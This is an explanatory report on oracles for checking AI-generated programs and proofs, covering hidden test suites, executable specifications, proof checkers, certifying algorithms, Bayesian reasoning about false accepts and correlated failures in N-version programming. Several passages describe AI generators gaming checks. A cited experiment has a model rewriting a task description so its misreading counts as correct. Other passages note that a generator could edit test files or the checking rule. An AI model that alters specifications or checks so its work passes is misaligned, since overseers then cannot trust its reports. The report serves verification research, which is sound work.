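# Proof checkers, hidden tests and executable specifications as independent checks on programs and proofs

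## What an oracle is and what it is asked to separate

In software testing, an oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program has behaved correctly. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work in 1978. An oracle can be a list of expected outputs or a second program that computes the same thing. Proof checkers play a similar role in mathematics. They are programs that accept a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. These checks have become more important because AI models now write programs and proofs in large numbers. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) describe coding agents that read a task description, write the program and its tests, fix what fails and declare the result ready for release, so all the evidence that the program works comes from the agent that wrote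 it.

In this report, the generator is the person or AI model that produces a program or proof, and a candidate is one output that the generator submits for checking. A specification states what a program must do or what a proof must establish. The oracle accepts or rejects each candidate. It makes a false accept when it accepts a wrong candidate, and a false reject when it rejects a correct one.

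Barr and colleagues define the two errors logically by comparing a real oracle D with a perfect oracle G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a) for every behaviour a, which rules out false accepts. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a) for every a, which rules out false rejects. Either property alone is easy to achieve, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. They hold that a test oracle cannot, in general, have both. They also let D be undefined for some behaviours, because many useful oracles give verdicts on only some behaviours.

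### A leap-year function that agrees with itself

Some wrong candidates are easy to spot: the program crashes, or it fails its own tests. A coherent false completion is harder. It is a wrong output whose parts (code, explanation, self-written tests) all agree with one another. Suppose a user asks for a function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and receives this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
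    """A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4."""
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2020) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2024) == True
```

The US Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* gives the full rule for the Gregorian calendar, today's civil calendar. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is a century year not divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be. The function returns true for all three. It is wrong on three years in every 400 but right on every year from 1901 to 2099, so hardly anyone who tried it on dates from their own lifetime would notice the error.

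The explanation, code and tests all agree with one another. The explanation gives the rule "divisible by 4", and the code computes exactly that. Applying the rule by hand to 2020, 2023 and 2024 gives the three values that the tests expect, and the code returns the same values. The tests are also correct, since the full leap-year rule gives the same results for those years.

A cleverer comparison of the code, explanation and tests would do no better. In the Julian calendar every fourth year was a leap year, so exactly the same code, explanation and tests would be a correct answer to a request for a Julian leap-year function and a wrong answer to a request for a Gregorian one. A procedure that takes only these three things as input must return the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A reader who spots the mistake is using knowledge of the calendar that comes from outside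 the answer.

Sion and April describe the general pattern under the heading "Consistency Is Not Correctness". The generator interprets the specification and derives both the program and the tests from that interpretation. Comparing the program with the tests can therefore expose places where the code departs from the interpretation, but not places where the interpretation departs from the specification.

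Asking the generator for more tests may not help either. If it adds a test for 1900, it will probably use its own rule to get the expected value, "true", and the test will pass. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with wrong expectations passes on the faulty code and covers it, so anyone who grades tests by passing and coverage will rate it highly.

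Running the code and recording its output does not help either. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a small language model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". They then had the model write tasks and programs to solve them, and ran the programs to produce an answer key. In the round they audited first, the key repeated the misreading on all 431 tasks where they could check it. After further training on such keys, the model gave the right answer on at most 3 percent of samples. When the keys came from a version of the model that had never learned the misreading, it gave the right answer on between 23 and 58 percent after three rounds. As Chauhan and colleagues note, the key's repetition of the misreading is close to true by construction. The same is true of the leap-year function, since running it on 1900 returns "true", which is a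 correct report of what the code does.

The mistakes in that experiment were planted. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied mistakes that models make unprompted in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five language models attempt tasks from three programming benchmarks, kept wrong solutions that failed no more than half of the reference tests, and asked the models to write tests. The tests exposed about 25 percent of the faults when a model worked from the task description alone, and about 14 percent when the faulty code was already in the conversation. Average line coverage was above 95 percent in both cases, so measuring coverage would not have revealed the problem. Even 25 percent is low, though the selection favoured faults that are hard to find.

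Stronger generators may produce fewer such cases. Sion and April looked for them with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on three small services and found none, because the model's programs were correct in all 15 runs.

### Three oracles on the same function

A hidden test suite is a set of tests that the generator cannot see while it produces the candidate. If one test requires `is_leap(1900)` to return false, the suite rejects the function, which returns true. This oracle takes the running program and a list of inputs with their expected outputs, and does not use the source code or the explanation. Its verdict covers only the listed inputs, so passing them gives only probabilistic evidence about the rest. A suite whose only century year was 2000 would have accepted the function. The verdict also depends on the expected outputs being correct, including the "false" for 1900.

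An executable specification is a specification that a machine can run or check against a program's behaviour. For the Gregorian calendar one line is enough:

```python
year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

A script can evaluate this line and the function side by side, starting in 1583, the first full year of the new calendar. They first disagree at 1700, and they also disagree at 1900. The script takes the program, the rule and a supply of years as inputs, so nobody has to look up the answer for each year. The verdict covers only the years the script tried. Any 400 consecutive years would be enough to check a program whose answer depends only on the remainder after division by 400, but a program with a special case for the year 3000 would pass unless the script reached that year. If the line itself is wrong, the verdict is wrong too.

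Such a specification can also be partial. The Gregorian calendar has 97 leap days in 400 years, according to the US Naval Observatory, and the function produces 100. Counting leap days is enough to reject the function, even without knowing which years are wrong. But the same count would accept a function that wrongly made 1900 a leap year and 2000 a common year.

Before a proof checker can be used, somebody must state what is to be proved. Here the statement is that, for every year y, `is_leap(y)` is true if and only if 4 divides y and either 100 does not divide y or 400 does. The program defines `is_leap(y)` as "4 divides y", so the right-to-left direction is immediate. The left-to-right direction requires deriving, from "4 divides y" alone, that 100 does not divide y or 400 does. This fails for 1900, which is divisible by 4 and 100 but not by 400. The statement is therefore false, so a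 generator has no valid proof to submit, but its negation can be proved in a few lines with 1900 as the counterexample.

The checker takes a formal statement, which includes a formal definition of the function, and a proof. If it accepts the proof, and its kernel (the small part of the software that makes the final check) is sound, the statement holds for every year. No finite set of tests can establish that for an arbitrary program. Acceptance doesn't show that the statement expresses the Gregorian rule or that the formal definition matches the code people will run. Rejection doesn't show that the function is wrong, because the checker also rejects a flawed proof about a correct function.

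Who writes the theorem matters a great deal. A generator working from the incorrect leap-year rule "divisible by 4" could state that `is_leap(y)` holds exactly when 4 divides y, prove it in one step, and add a machine-checked proof to the parts that already agree.

### The oracle problem

In all three cases somebody knew that 1900 was a common year, or knew a rule that implies it. Anyone with an almanac can check a leap year in a minute, but finding the right answer for other programs often takes far more work, and sometimes nobody knows it. Testers call this the oracle problem. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described "non-testable" programs, which people write to find an answer they don't already have. Barr and colleagues observe that when there is no specification or other automatic source for the answer, the last source is a person, who may have to judge outputs one at a time.

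Language models have not removed the difficulty. *Nexus* (2025) examines why tests were incorrect when GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, wrote them from plain descriptions of programming tasks. On the six benchmarks with complete figures, the expected output was wrong in about 80 to 91 percent of the incorrect tests, and the input was wrong in the rest. This suggests that choosing an input to test, such as the year 1900, is easier than giving the correct output for it.

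Testers have found partial substitutes. One is to look for crashes. Another is to check a relation that must hold between several runs. Barr and colleagues give the example of the exponential function, whose results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, so a tester can check them without knowing the correct value of either. A third is the pseudo-oracle, an independently produced second version of the program. If the two versions disagree, at least one has a fault.

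Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tried a low-effort form of the pseudo-oracle. They drew ten programs per task from the same model, ran them on 1,000 generated inputs, and compared the outputs. Averaged over 16 models, the programs disagreed on about two-thirds of the tasks on which the model made errors. There were no false alarms, but this assumes that each input has exactly one right output. Where a task leaves something open, two correct programs may differ. The remaining third is like the leap-year case, where ten programs that test only for divisibility by 4 all wrongly classify 1900 as a leap year. On MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, the average error was still 19 percent on tasks where the programs showed no disagreement.

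A poor oracle can also reject correct programs. In a small manual sample, *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) found that oracles from the model GPT-4o often failed correct code, frequently because of overcomplicated comparisons. Sion and April had a fresh instance of the model write independent tests, and a release gate built on those tests blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 runs, mostly because their own test-running software called every test function without arguments. With that fixed, the gate still blocked correct programs in 8 of 15 runs, although only 0.7 percent of the tests were wrong. One wrong test is enough to reject a program, so even a low rate of wrong tests can block many correct programs.

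### Visible and hidden checks

Sion and April distinguish a visible suite, which the generator can consult, from a hidden suite, which somebody derives from the same specification and never shows to the generator. A visible suite is useful as guidance, but the generator can also write code that fits only its tests. For example, a function that returns true for 2020 and 2024 and false for everything else passes all three tests above. The generator would have to guess the contents of a hidden suite to pass it this way.

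The tests stay hidden, but the specification should be public, since a generator can hardly be faulted for breaking a rule it was never given. Secrecy matters less as a check covers more cases. The proof obligation for the Gregorian leap-year rule can be entirely public, because the only honest way to meet it for every year is to write a correct function. A test on the year 1900, by contrast, loses most of its value once the generator has seen it.

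Hiding a test does not make it more accurate. In a pilot on 20 small functions, Sion and April found only one program that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. The hidden tests checked for a particular result on a negative input that the task description did not cover, so the program had not violated the description.

### One function, three specifications

Every verdict depends on a specification. A leap-year function that returns true for 1900 is wrong under the Gregorian calendar but correct if it is meant to match Excel, which deliberately treats 1900 as a leap year. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* traces the behaviour to Lotus 1-2-3, an older spreadsheet with which Excel had to be compatible. Correcting it would shift almost all dates in existing worksheets by one day, while the only harm in leaving it is wrong weekdays for dates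 before 1 March 1900.

When an Ecma committee standardised the file format, it made the behaviour binding. Under the text reproduced in docx4java's *Date Representation*, software using the 1900 date system "shall treat 1900 as though it was a leap year". Microsoft's *SpreadsheetML Dates* defends the decision with the example of a formula that compares today's date with 39013, the number for 23 October 2006. If the committee had corrected the behaviour, that number would have meant 24 October.

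| Year | The function | Gregorian calendar | Julian calendar | Excel's 1900 date system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | leap | common | leap | leap |
| 2000 | leap | leap | leap | leap |
| 2100 | leap | common | leap | common |

A function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is right for the Julian calendar but wrong for the civil one. For a spreadsheet that must match Excel, it is right on 1900, which Excel treats as a leap year, but wrong on 2100, which Excel correctly treats as a common year. A hidden test that expects "false" for 1900 therefore catches an error in a calendar program but wrongly rejects a spreadsheet library that matches Excel.

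A generator that can alter the specification can therefore have its output accepted without correcting anything. Chauhan and colleagues found this when they asked their model for "at most n" tasks on lists that do not contain n, where misreading the phrase as "less than n" does not change the answer. The model often wrote the request into the task description instead, in some cases as a new rule such as "the cap itself does not count", which makes the misreading correct. An answer key from a model without the misreading then matched the key from the model with it, because both followed the description as written.

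## How much a passed check proves in theory

How much confidence a passed check deserves depends mainly on how often wrong candidates pass it too. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a candidate is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong:

posterior odds = prior odds × (pass rate of correct candidates ÷ pass rate of wrong candidates)

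The prior odds apply before the check and the posterior odds after a pass. The pass rate of wrong candidates is the false-accept rate.

Suppose a generator gets a certain kind of task right 10 percent of the time, so the prior odds that a program is correct are 1 to 9. If a test suite passes 95 percent of correct programs and 20 percent of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 95/20, or 4.75. The posterior odds are then 4.75 to 9, so a program that passes has about a 35 percent chance of being correct. If the suite passes only 0.1 percent of wrong programs, the ratio is 950 and the chance is about 99 percent. Counting programs gives the same result: of 1,000 candidates, 100 are correct and 95 of those pass. Of the 900 wrong ones, 180 pass the weaker suite and about one passes the stricter suite.

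False rejects lower this figure much less. If the stricter suite failed half of all correct programs, a program that passed would still have a 98 percent chance of being correct. Sion and April's model-written tests were wrong 0.7 percent of the time, so a suite of 100 such tests would fail about half of all correct programs if the errors were independent. That would waste a lot of good work, but a pass would still be strong evidence as long as few wrong programs passed.

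Bad enough tests can make a pass worthless. *CVeDRL* (2026) derives that passing model-written tests raises the probability that a program is correct only if the chance that a test's expected result is valid exceeds 1/(1 + c), where c is the average share of the program's branches that the tests run. With half the branches covered, more than two-thirds of the tests must be valid. The formula follows if c is also the chance that a test exposes the fault. That assumption is generous, because the tests that Konstantinou and colleagues collected ran nearly every line and still missed most of the faults.

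### Agreement among parts from one source

A generator will usually write code that passes its own tests, whether or not it has read the task correctly. The pass rates in the two cases are both close to 1, so their ratio is too, and a pass leaves a 10 percent prior probability of a correct reading at about 10 percent.

Philosophers have studied the same problem using witnesses instead of programs. In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly probable, because there are so many possible false stories that liars would rarely choose the same one. Laurence BonJour went further in 1985, arguing that agreement could do this even if no single report had any credibility on its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, the dispute ended in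 Lewis's favour, at least on the usual definition of independence. Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) gives a general proof.

Two witnesses are conditionally independent if, once we fix whether the story is true, hearing one does not change the probability of what the other will say. The likelihood ratios of their reports then multiply. A report with no credibility is equally likely whether the story is true or false, so its ratio is 1, and the product for any number of such reports is also 1.

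Suppose each witness would tell the story 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 4. One report then raises the probability that the story is true from 10 percent to 31 percent, and a second, independent report raises it to 64 percent. If the second witness merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 31 percent. An explanation and a set of tests that a generator derives from its own reading of the request are repetitions of this kind. A test that somebody else derives from the specification can add evidence with its own likelihood ratio, as long as its errors are independent of the generator's.

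*B4* (2024) models the choice among programs when the tests may be wrong too. The model records which programs pass which tests, then looks for the way of labelling each program and test "correct" or "incorrect" with the highest posterior probability. One of its unknowns is the chance that an incorrect program passes an incorrect test. When that chance is low, a program and a test that agree are probably both right. A shared misreading pushes the chance towards 1, as when a leap-year function and its test both treat 1900 as a leap year.

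No measure of agreement based only on the contents of reports can guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, even if the measure gives more weight to surprising matches. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, for reports that are independent, individually credible and equally reliable. Bovens and Hartmann constructed two sets of three statements, one of which is more likely to be true if the sources are fairly unreliable, and the other if they are more reliable. A score based only on contents ranks the sets the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who say the same thing.

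A reviewer therefore can't turn a match between code, comments and tests into a probability without knowing something about how reliable the people who wrote them are. Some philosophers object to the theorems. Michael Huemer rejects the standard definition of independence, and Ted Poston argues that the result against BonJour is an artefact of the probabilistic framework. Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggest a milder conclusion. On almost every established measure of coherence, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases.

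### Random tests and chosen tests

Suppose a program is wrong on a share p of all inputs, and a tester draws inputs at random, each independently of the others. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − p. All n tests miss it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times:

chance of passing n tests = (1 − p)ⁿ

The leap-year function is wrong on three years in every 400, so p is 0.0075. The table gives its chance of passing and the probability that a passing program is correct, starting from a prior of 10 percent. The calculation assumes that correct programs always pass and that every wrong candidate has this fault.

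| Test | Chance that the faulty function passes | Probability that a program that passes is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random years | 93% | 11% |
| 100 random years | 47% | 19% |
| 400 random years | 5% | 69% |
| 1,000 random years | 0.05% | 99.5% |
| The year 1900 alone | 0% | 100% |

A tester who knows that calendar rules tend to change at century years will try 1900 early and learn more from that one test than from 1,000 random ones. The advantage holds only for the fault the tester had in mind, so a function that handles 1900 correctly but treats 2000 as a non-leap year would pass the test.

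The share p also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. The leap-year function makes no mistakes on years from 1901 to 2099, so if the tester draws only from those years, p is zero and the function passes any number of tests. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) gives a general bound for cases where some wrong programs agree with the correct one on every test in use. The probability that a passing program is correct is then at most the generator's chance of writing a correct program divided by its chance of writing any program that agrees with the correct one on all those tests. If 10 percent of a generator's programs follow the Gregorian rule and 30 percent test only for divisibility by 4, tests on years from 1901 to 2099 cannot raise the probability above 25 percent.

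A clean run of n random tests can't rule out small error rates. A program that is wrong on about 3/n of inputs still has a 5 percent chance of passing all n tests. To rule out an error rate of one in a million with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about three million random tests, each with a correct expected output.

### Picking the candidate that passes

People who use AI models to write programs often generate many candidates and keep one that passes. If every attempt has the same 10 percent chance of being correct, this does no harm, because earlier failures don't change how likely the passing candidate is to be correct. But if the generator cannot do the task, every candidate is wrong, and more attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass.

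If a test suite has a false-accept rate of 1 percent and 500 wrong candidates are run against it, the chance that all 500 fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. The chance that at least one passes is therefore above 99 percent, and on average five pass. To keep the chance of any false accept down to 1 percent, the suite would need a false-accept rate of about 1 in 50,000.

Most real workloads mix tasks that the generator can do with tasks that it can't. Suppose it succeeds half the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest, and the suite passes 95 percent of correct programs and 1 percent of wrong ones. With a single attempt per task, about 97 percent of the accepted programs are correct. If the generator can keep trying up to 500 times per task, nearly every task ends with an accepted program, but only about half of those programs are correct, because almost all the tasks it can't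 do now end in false accepts.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds the same pattern with human-written unit tests (short automatic tests of single pieces of code). It penalizes programs that pass the tests but contain bugs (false positives), and simulates how the average reward changes with the number of attempts. The reward soon stops growing and can then fall, because early attempts solve the easy tasks and the remaining ones are more prone to false positives. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. The problem is worse for weaker models, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirms the link between a model's accuracy and its false positives on three sets of programming tasks.

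A second suite, held back until a candidate is chosen, can catch many of the wrong candidates that pass the first. If it also has a false-accept rate of 1 percent and its errors are independent of the first suite's, a wrong candidate that passed the first suite has only a 1 percent chance of passing the second. This benefit disappears if the generator makes another 500 attempts every time the second suite rejects a candidate.

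### Proof checkers and interactive proofs

If a proof checker's logic is sound and its code implements that logic correctly, it never accepts a proof of a false statement, so its false-accept rate for the formal statement is zero. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, that rate is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so a pass makes the statement certain whatever the prior was. This holds even if half a million attempts failed before a proof was accepted. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which drew as many as 10,000 samples per problem in some of its experiments, notes that unit tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers and that their errors matter when a model samples repeatedly.

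The zero depends on both conditions, and real checkers have had bugs. It also applies only to the formal statement. If one formal statement in a hundred differs from what its author meant, an accepted proof gives about 99 percent confidence in the intended claim, however good the checker is.

Interactive proofs fall between tests and proofs because they have a small, fixed false-accept rate. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover and decides whether to believe it. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a classic example. Two graphs (networks of points and lines) are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover claims that two large graphs are not isomorphic, and nobody knows a general, easily checked certificate for such claims.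 The verifier picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a capable prover can always tell, but if they are, the shuffled graph fits both equally well and the prover can only guess.

A false claim survives one round with probability 1/2 and 23 rounds with probability 1/2²³, about one in 8.4 million. This is the same formula as for random tests, where p is the chance that one test exposes the fault, with p equal to 1/2. In ordinary testing p is unknown and depends on the fault, and it is tiny when the fault is subtle. Here the verifier's question fixes p at 1/2 for every false claim, however clever the prover is. The prover must not see the verifier's random choices, just as a generator must not see a hidden test.

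Shu and colleagues built 100 tasks on this principle, each with a false-accept rate of at most 1/2²³, so an acceptance is almost conclusive. They used only true claims, yet GPT-5.6-Sol got an average of 62 accepted and the smaller GPT-5.6-Terra got 41, so a failure on these tasks is hardly evidence against the claim. In some failed runs, the agent had found the right method but then broke the protocol or ran out of time.

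The guarantee covers every possible prover, but an ordinary false-accept rate does not. The 1 percent in the earlier example is an average over some collection of wrong programs, and a generator that looks for gaps in the test suite will produce a different collection. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a design called Self-Proving Models, in which the verifier's guarantee must hold against every prover, while the model's success in convincing the verifier is only an average over inputs.

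The calculation also does not hold if the verifier makes the same mistake in every round. *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the bound as qᵀ, where q is the chance that a false claim passes one round and T is the number of rounds, but adds that the formal guarantees do not automatically hold when the verifier is a language model. Such a verifier may miss a flawed argument near the limit of its ability, and asking it again may not help. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) concludes that, in AI-assisted economic theory, a claim is not certified just because a verifier failed to find a flaw in it.

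### Answers that carry their own evidence

Proving a large program correct for all inputs is often too much work, but it can be enough to show that the one answer the user received is right. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea, called program checking, in the late 1980s. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a checker that receives an input and the program's answer, and may run the program on other inputs it chooses. The checker accepts with high probability if the program is correct on all inputs, and rejects with high probability if this particular answer is wrong. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may either accept or reject.

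Blum and Kannan's checker for graph isomorphism uses the shuffling test from the interactive proof, with the program as the prover. When the program reports that two graphs are not isomorphic, the checker picks one of them at random, shuffles it, and runs the program to test whether the result is isomorphic to the first graph. If the report was wrong, the shuffled graph gives no information about which graph the checker picked, so each round has a one-half chance of exposing the error.

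McConnell and colleagues prefer a different arrangement, the certifying algorithm. The program returns its answer together with a witness, a piece of extra data from which a very simple checker can confirm the answer. The greatest common divisor is a small example. Asked for the largest whole number that divides both 330 and 252, the program answers 6 and adds the witness 13 and −17. The checker confirms two facts:

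- 6 divides 330 and 252.
- 13 × 330 − 17 × 252 = 6.

Any number that divides both 330 and 252 also divides 13 × 330 − 17 × 252, which is 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A wrong answer has no valid witness. The number 3 divides both inputs, so a user who checked only divisibility might accept it, but no sum of multiples of 330 and 252 equals 3, because every such sum is a multiple of 6. The number 12 equals such a sum but does not divide 330. The user can check the answer without knowing how the program found 13 and −17 or why such numbers always exist.

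Mehlhorn and Näher came to this approach through a bug in their software library, LEDA. The library included a program that tests whether a graph is planar, meaning that one can draw it without crossing lines. They had tried it on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They needed several days to find the mistake. The underlying algorithm was correct, and users had believed the program partly for that reason. Later versions support a "no" answer by identifying one of two small forbidden patterns in the graph, which a simple checker can confirm.

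In Bayes' rule, a correct checker for witnesses has a false-accept rate of zero, like a proof checker, but its guarantee covers only a single answer. Trying 500 wrong answers does not help a generator, because none of them has a valid witness. The witness depends only on the problem's specification, as Namjoshi and Zuck point out in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, so one checker can serve every program that solves the problem. For sorting, the witness is a list showing where each output item stood in the input. A formally verified checker of 14 lines confirms the result in two short loops, so its running time grows in proportion to the length of the list.

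Having a program produce a witness on each run can take much less effort than proving it correct for all inputs. Namjoshi and Zuck compare two projects on the same kind of compiler step, each with about 1,000 lines of code. One team proved the step correct for all programs, which took roughly 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year. The other team had the step produce a witness each time it ran, which took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks.

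Even with this method, the program may fail on the next input, and the user then gets a rejected answer instead of a correct one. McConnell and colleagues report that certification makes planarity testing two to ten times slower, and that for some problems nobody had yet found a witness that could be computed efficiently.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what programs do. "Non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it, and "decide" means giving the right answer for every program in finite time. Being a correct leap-year function is such a property. To see why no algorithm can decide it, take any program `a` and input `i`, and write:

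```python
def is_leap(year):
    run(a, i)
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

This function gives the right answer for every year if `a` eventually stops on input `i`, and never answers if `a` runs forever. An algorithm that could always recognise correct leap-year functions would therefore also determine whether `a` stops on `i`. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do that for all programs and inputs, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

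No oracle can return a correct verdict on every program. This limit supports Barr and colleagues' view that an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete, and more effort would not remove it. Any sound oracle that always answers must reject some correct programs. Proofs have a similar limit, because in any sound formal proof system some correct programs have no proof of correctness.

The theorem is about all programs at once and does not affect most practical work. A proof checker only has to check each step of a finite proof that somebody has supplied, not discover whether the program is correct. A person or a model can prove a particular program correct, and a programming language can exclude the difficult cases. In a language with only remainders, comparisons and logical connectives, and no loops, testing a finite number of years is enough to check any leap-year function completely,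 because its answers must repeat in a fixed cycle beyond the largest number that appears in the program. The theorem also does not apply to programs with a finite number of states, though in practice there may be too many states to check, since m two-state components running side by side can have 2ᵐ states between them.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but a checker can confirm that a particular program halts if it is given a suitable witness. The witness is a number of steps within which the program stops. The checker runs the program for that many steps, which may take a long time, and checks whether it has stopped.

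## Whether the checker and the generator make the same mistakes

Multiplying the error rates of two checks, or of a generator and its checker, is valid only if their errors are independent. A test suite that misses 10 percent of faults on average may miss nearly all the faults that a particular generator makes.

A check is independent if its errors are not tied to the generator's errors and the generator cannot influence the verdict. Several different kinds of separation contribute to this, and each can be missing on its own:

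| What is separate | How a check of the leap-year function could lack it |
|---|---|
| Authorship | The generator writes the tests itself. |
| Information | The generator can read the tests before it submits the function. |
| Authority | The expected answers come from a source that also treats 1900 as a leap year. |
| Implementation | The function and the checking script call the same faulty date library. |
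| Control | The generator can edit the test file or the program that reports the result. |

A check can be independent in four ways and still accept a faulty leap-year function. Suppose a colleague who has never seen the function writes a hidden test suite in another programming language and runs it on a locked server. To get the expected answers, she adds one day to 28 February of each year in Excel. Excel wrongly gives 29 February for 1900, so her test expects "true" and the function, which makes the same mistake, passes. A test for 2100 would have caught the fault, because Excel treats that year correctly.

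A script that applies the US Naval Observatory's rule relies on an excellent authority, but if the script sits in a folder that the generator can edit, the generator can replace the rule. Implementing checkers separately also doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes, since two different proof checkers have both accepted the same false proof.

### Why separately written programs fail together

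Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If versions failed independently, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs would fail together once in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the share of all the versions programmers might write that fail on x. For a given input, two separately written versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The overall probability of joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over the inputs that occur in use. The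 average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability under independence. The variance is never negative, and is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult.

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs defeat each version half the time, and that the other inputs never cause a failure:

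- Each version fails on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of inputs.
- Independence predicts that both fail on 0.005² = 0.000025 of inputs.
- In fact both fail on 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 of inputs, a hundred times as many.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain this intuitively in *Modelling software design diversity*. When one version fails, the input is probably a difficult one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. In this example, its chance of failing rises from 0.5 percent to 50 percent. A majority vote among three versions would fail exactly as often as a single version, because at least two of the three fail half the time on a difficult input.

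The same reasoning applies to a generator and its checker. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses b(x) for the chance that the generator makes a certain kind of error on task x, and t(x) for the chance that the checker misses that error. The chance that an error gets past the checker is then:

mean of b × mean of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss errors on the tasks where the generator tends to make them. More errors then get through than you would expect from the two average rates.

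Littlewood and Miller (1989) had extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in the same way, to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the variance is replaced by the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. For example, if method A fails half the time on 1 percent of inputs and method B fails half the time on a different 1 percent, a version from each will never fail together, although independence predicts 25 joint failures per million inputs. If half of each difficult set overlaps with the other, joint failures rise to 1,250 per million, 50 times the prediction.

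Using different methods therefore helps only if they make different inputs difficult. That is hard to establish in advance because estimating the difficulty of an input would take many separately written versions, as Littlewood and colleagues point out. Keeping teams apart can also make errors in the requirements harder to catch. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because they would have required limits on the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch these errors.

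### An experiment with 27 programmers

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the screening would not remove shared faults. All 27 versions then ran on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a reference program.

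Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs, roughly a tenth as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. One version failed 231 times from this mistake and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis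 and geometry, not to the specification. The shared faults they had examined all occurred at both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

Combining the versions still reduced the average failure rate, from about 7 in 10,000 for single versions to 4 in 100,000 for groups of three that voted. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for these groups would have been about one in a million, going by the published failure rates. The groups varied a lot, though, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

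Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its programmers had followed no proper development method and had tested too little, and that the problem was too small. Its specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 in their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). That study had found few identical faults, which they took as evidence that a disciplined process could keep failures independent.

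In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the published UCLA results contained no test of independence. The study counted identical faults, but two versions can also fail on the same input because of different faults. They added that the longer specification prescribed algorithms, which left the versions less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had run a similar analysis on 20 programs for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to the reply, that group also rejected independence.

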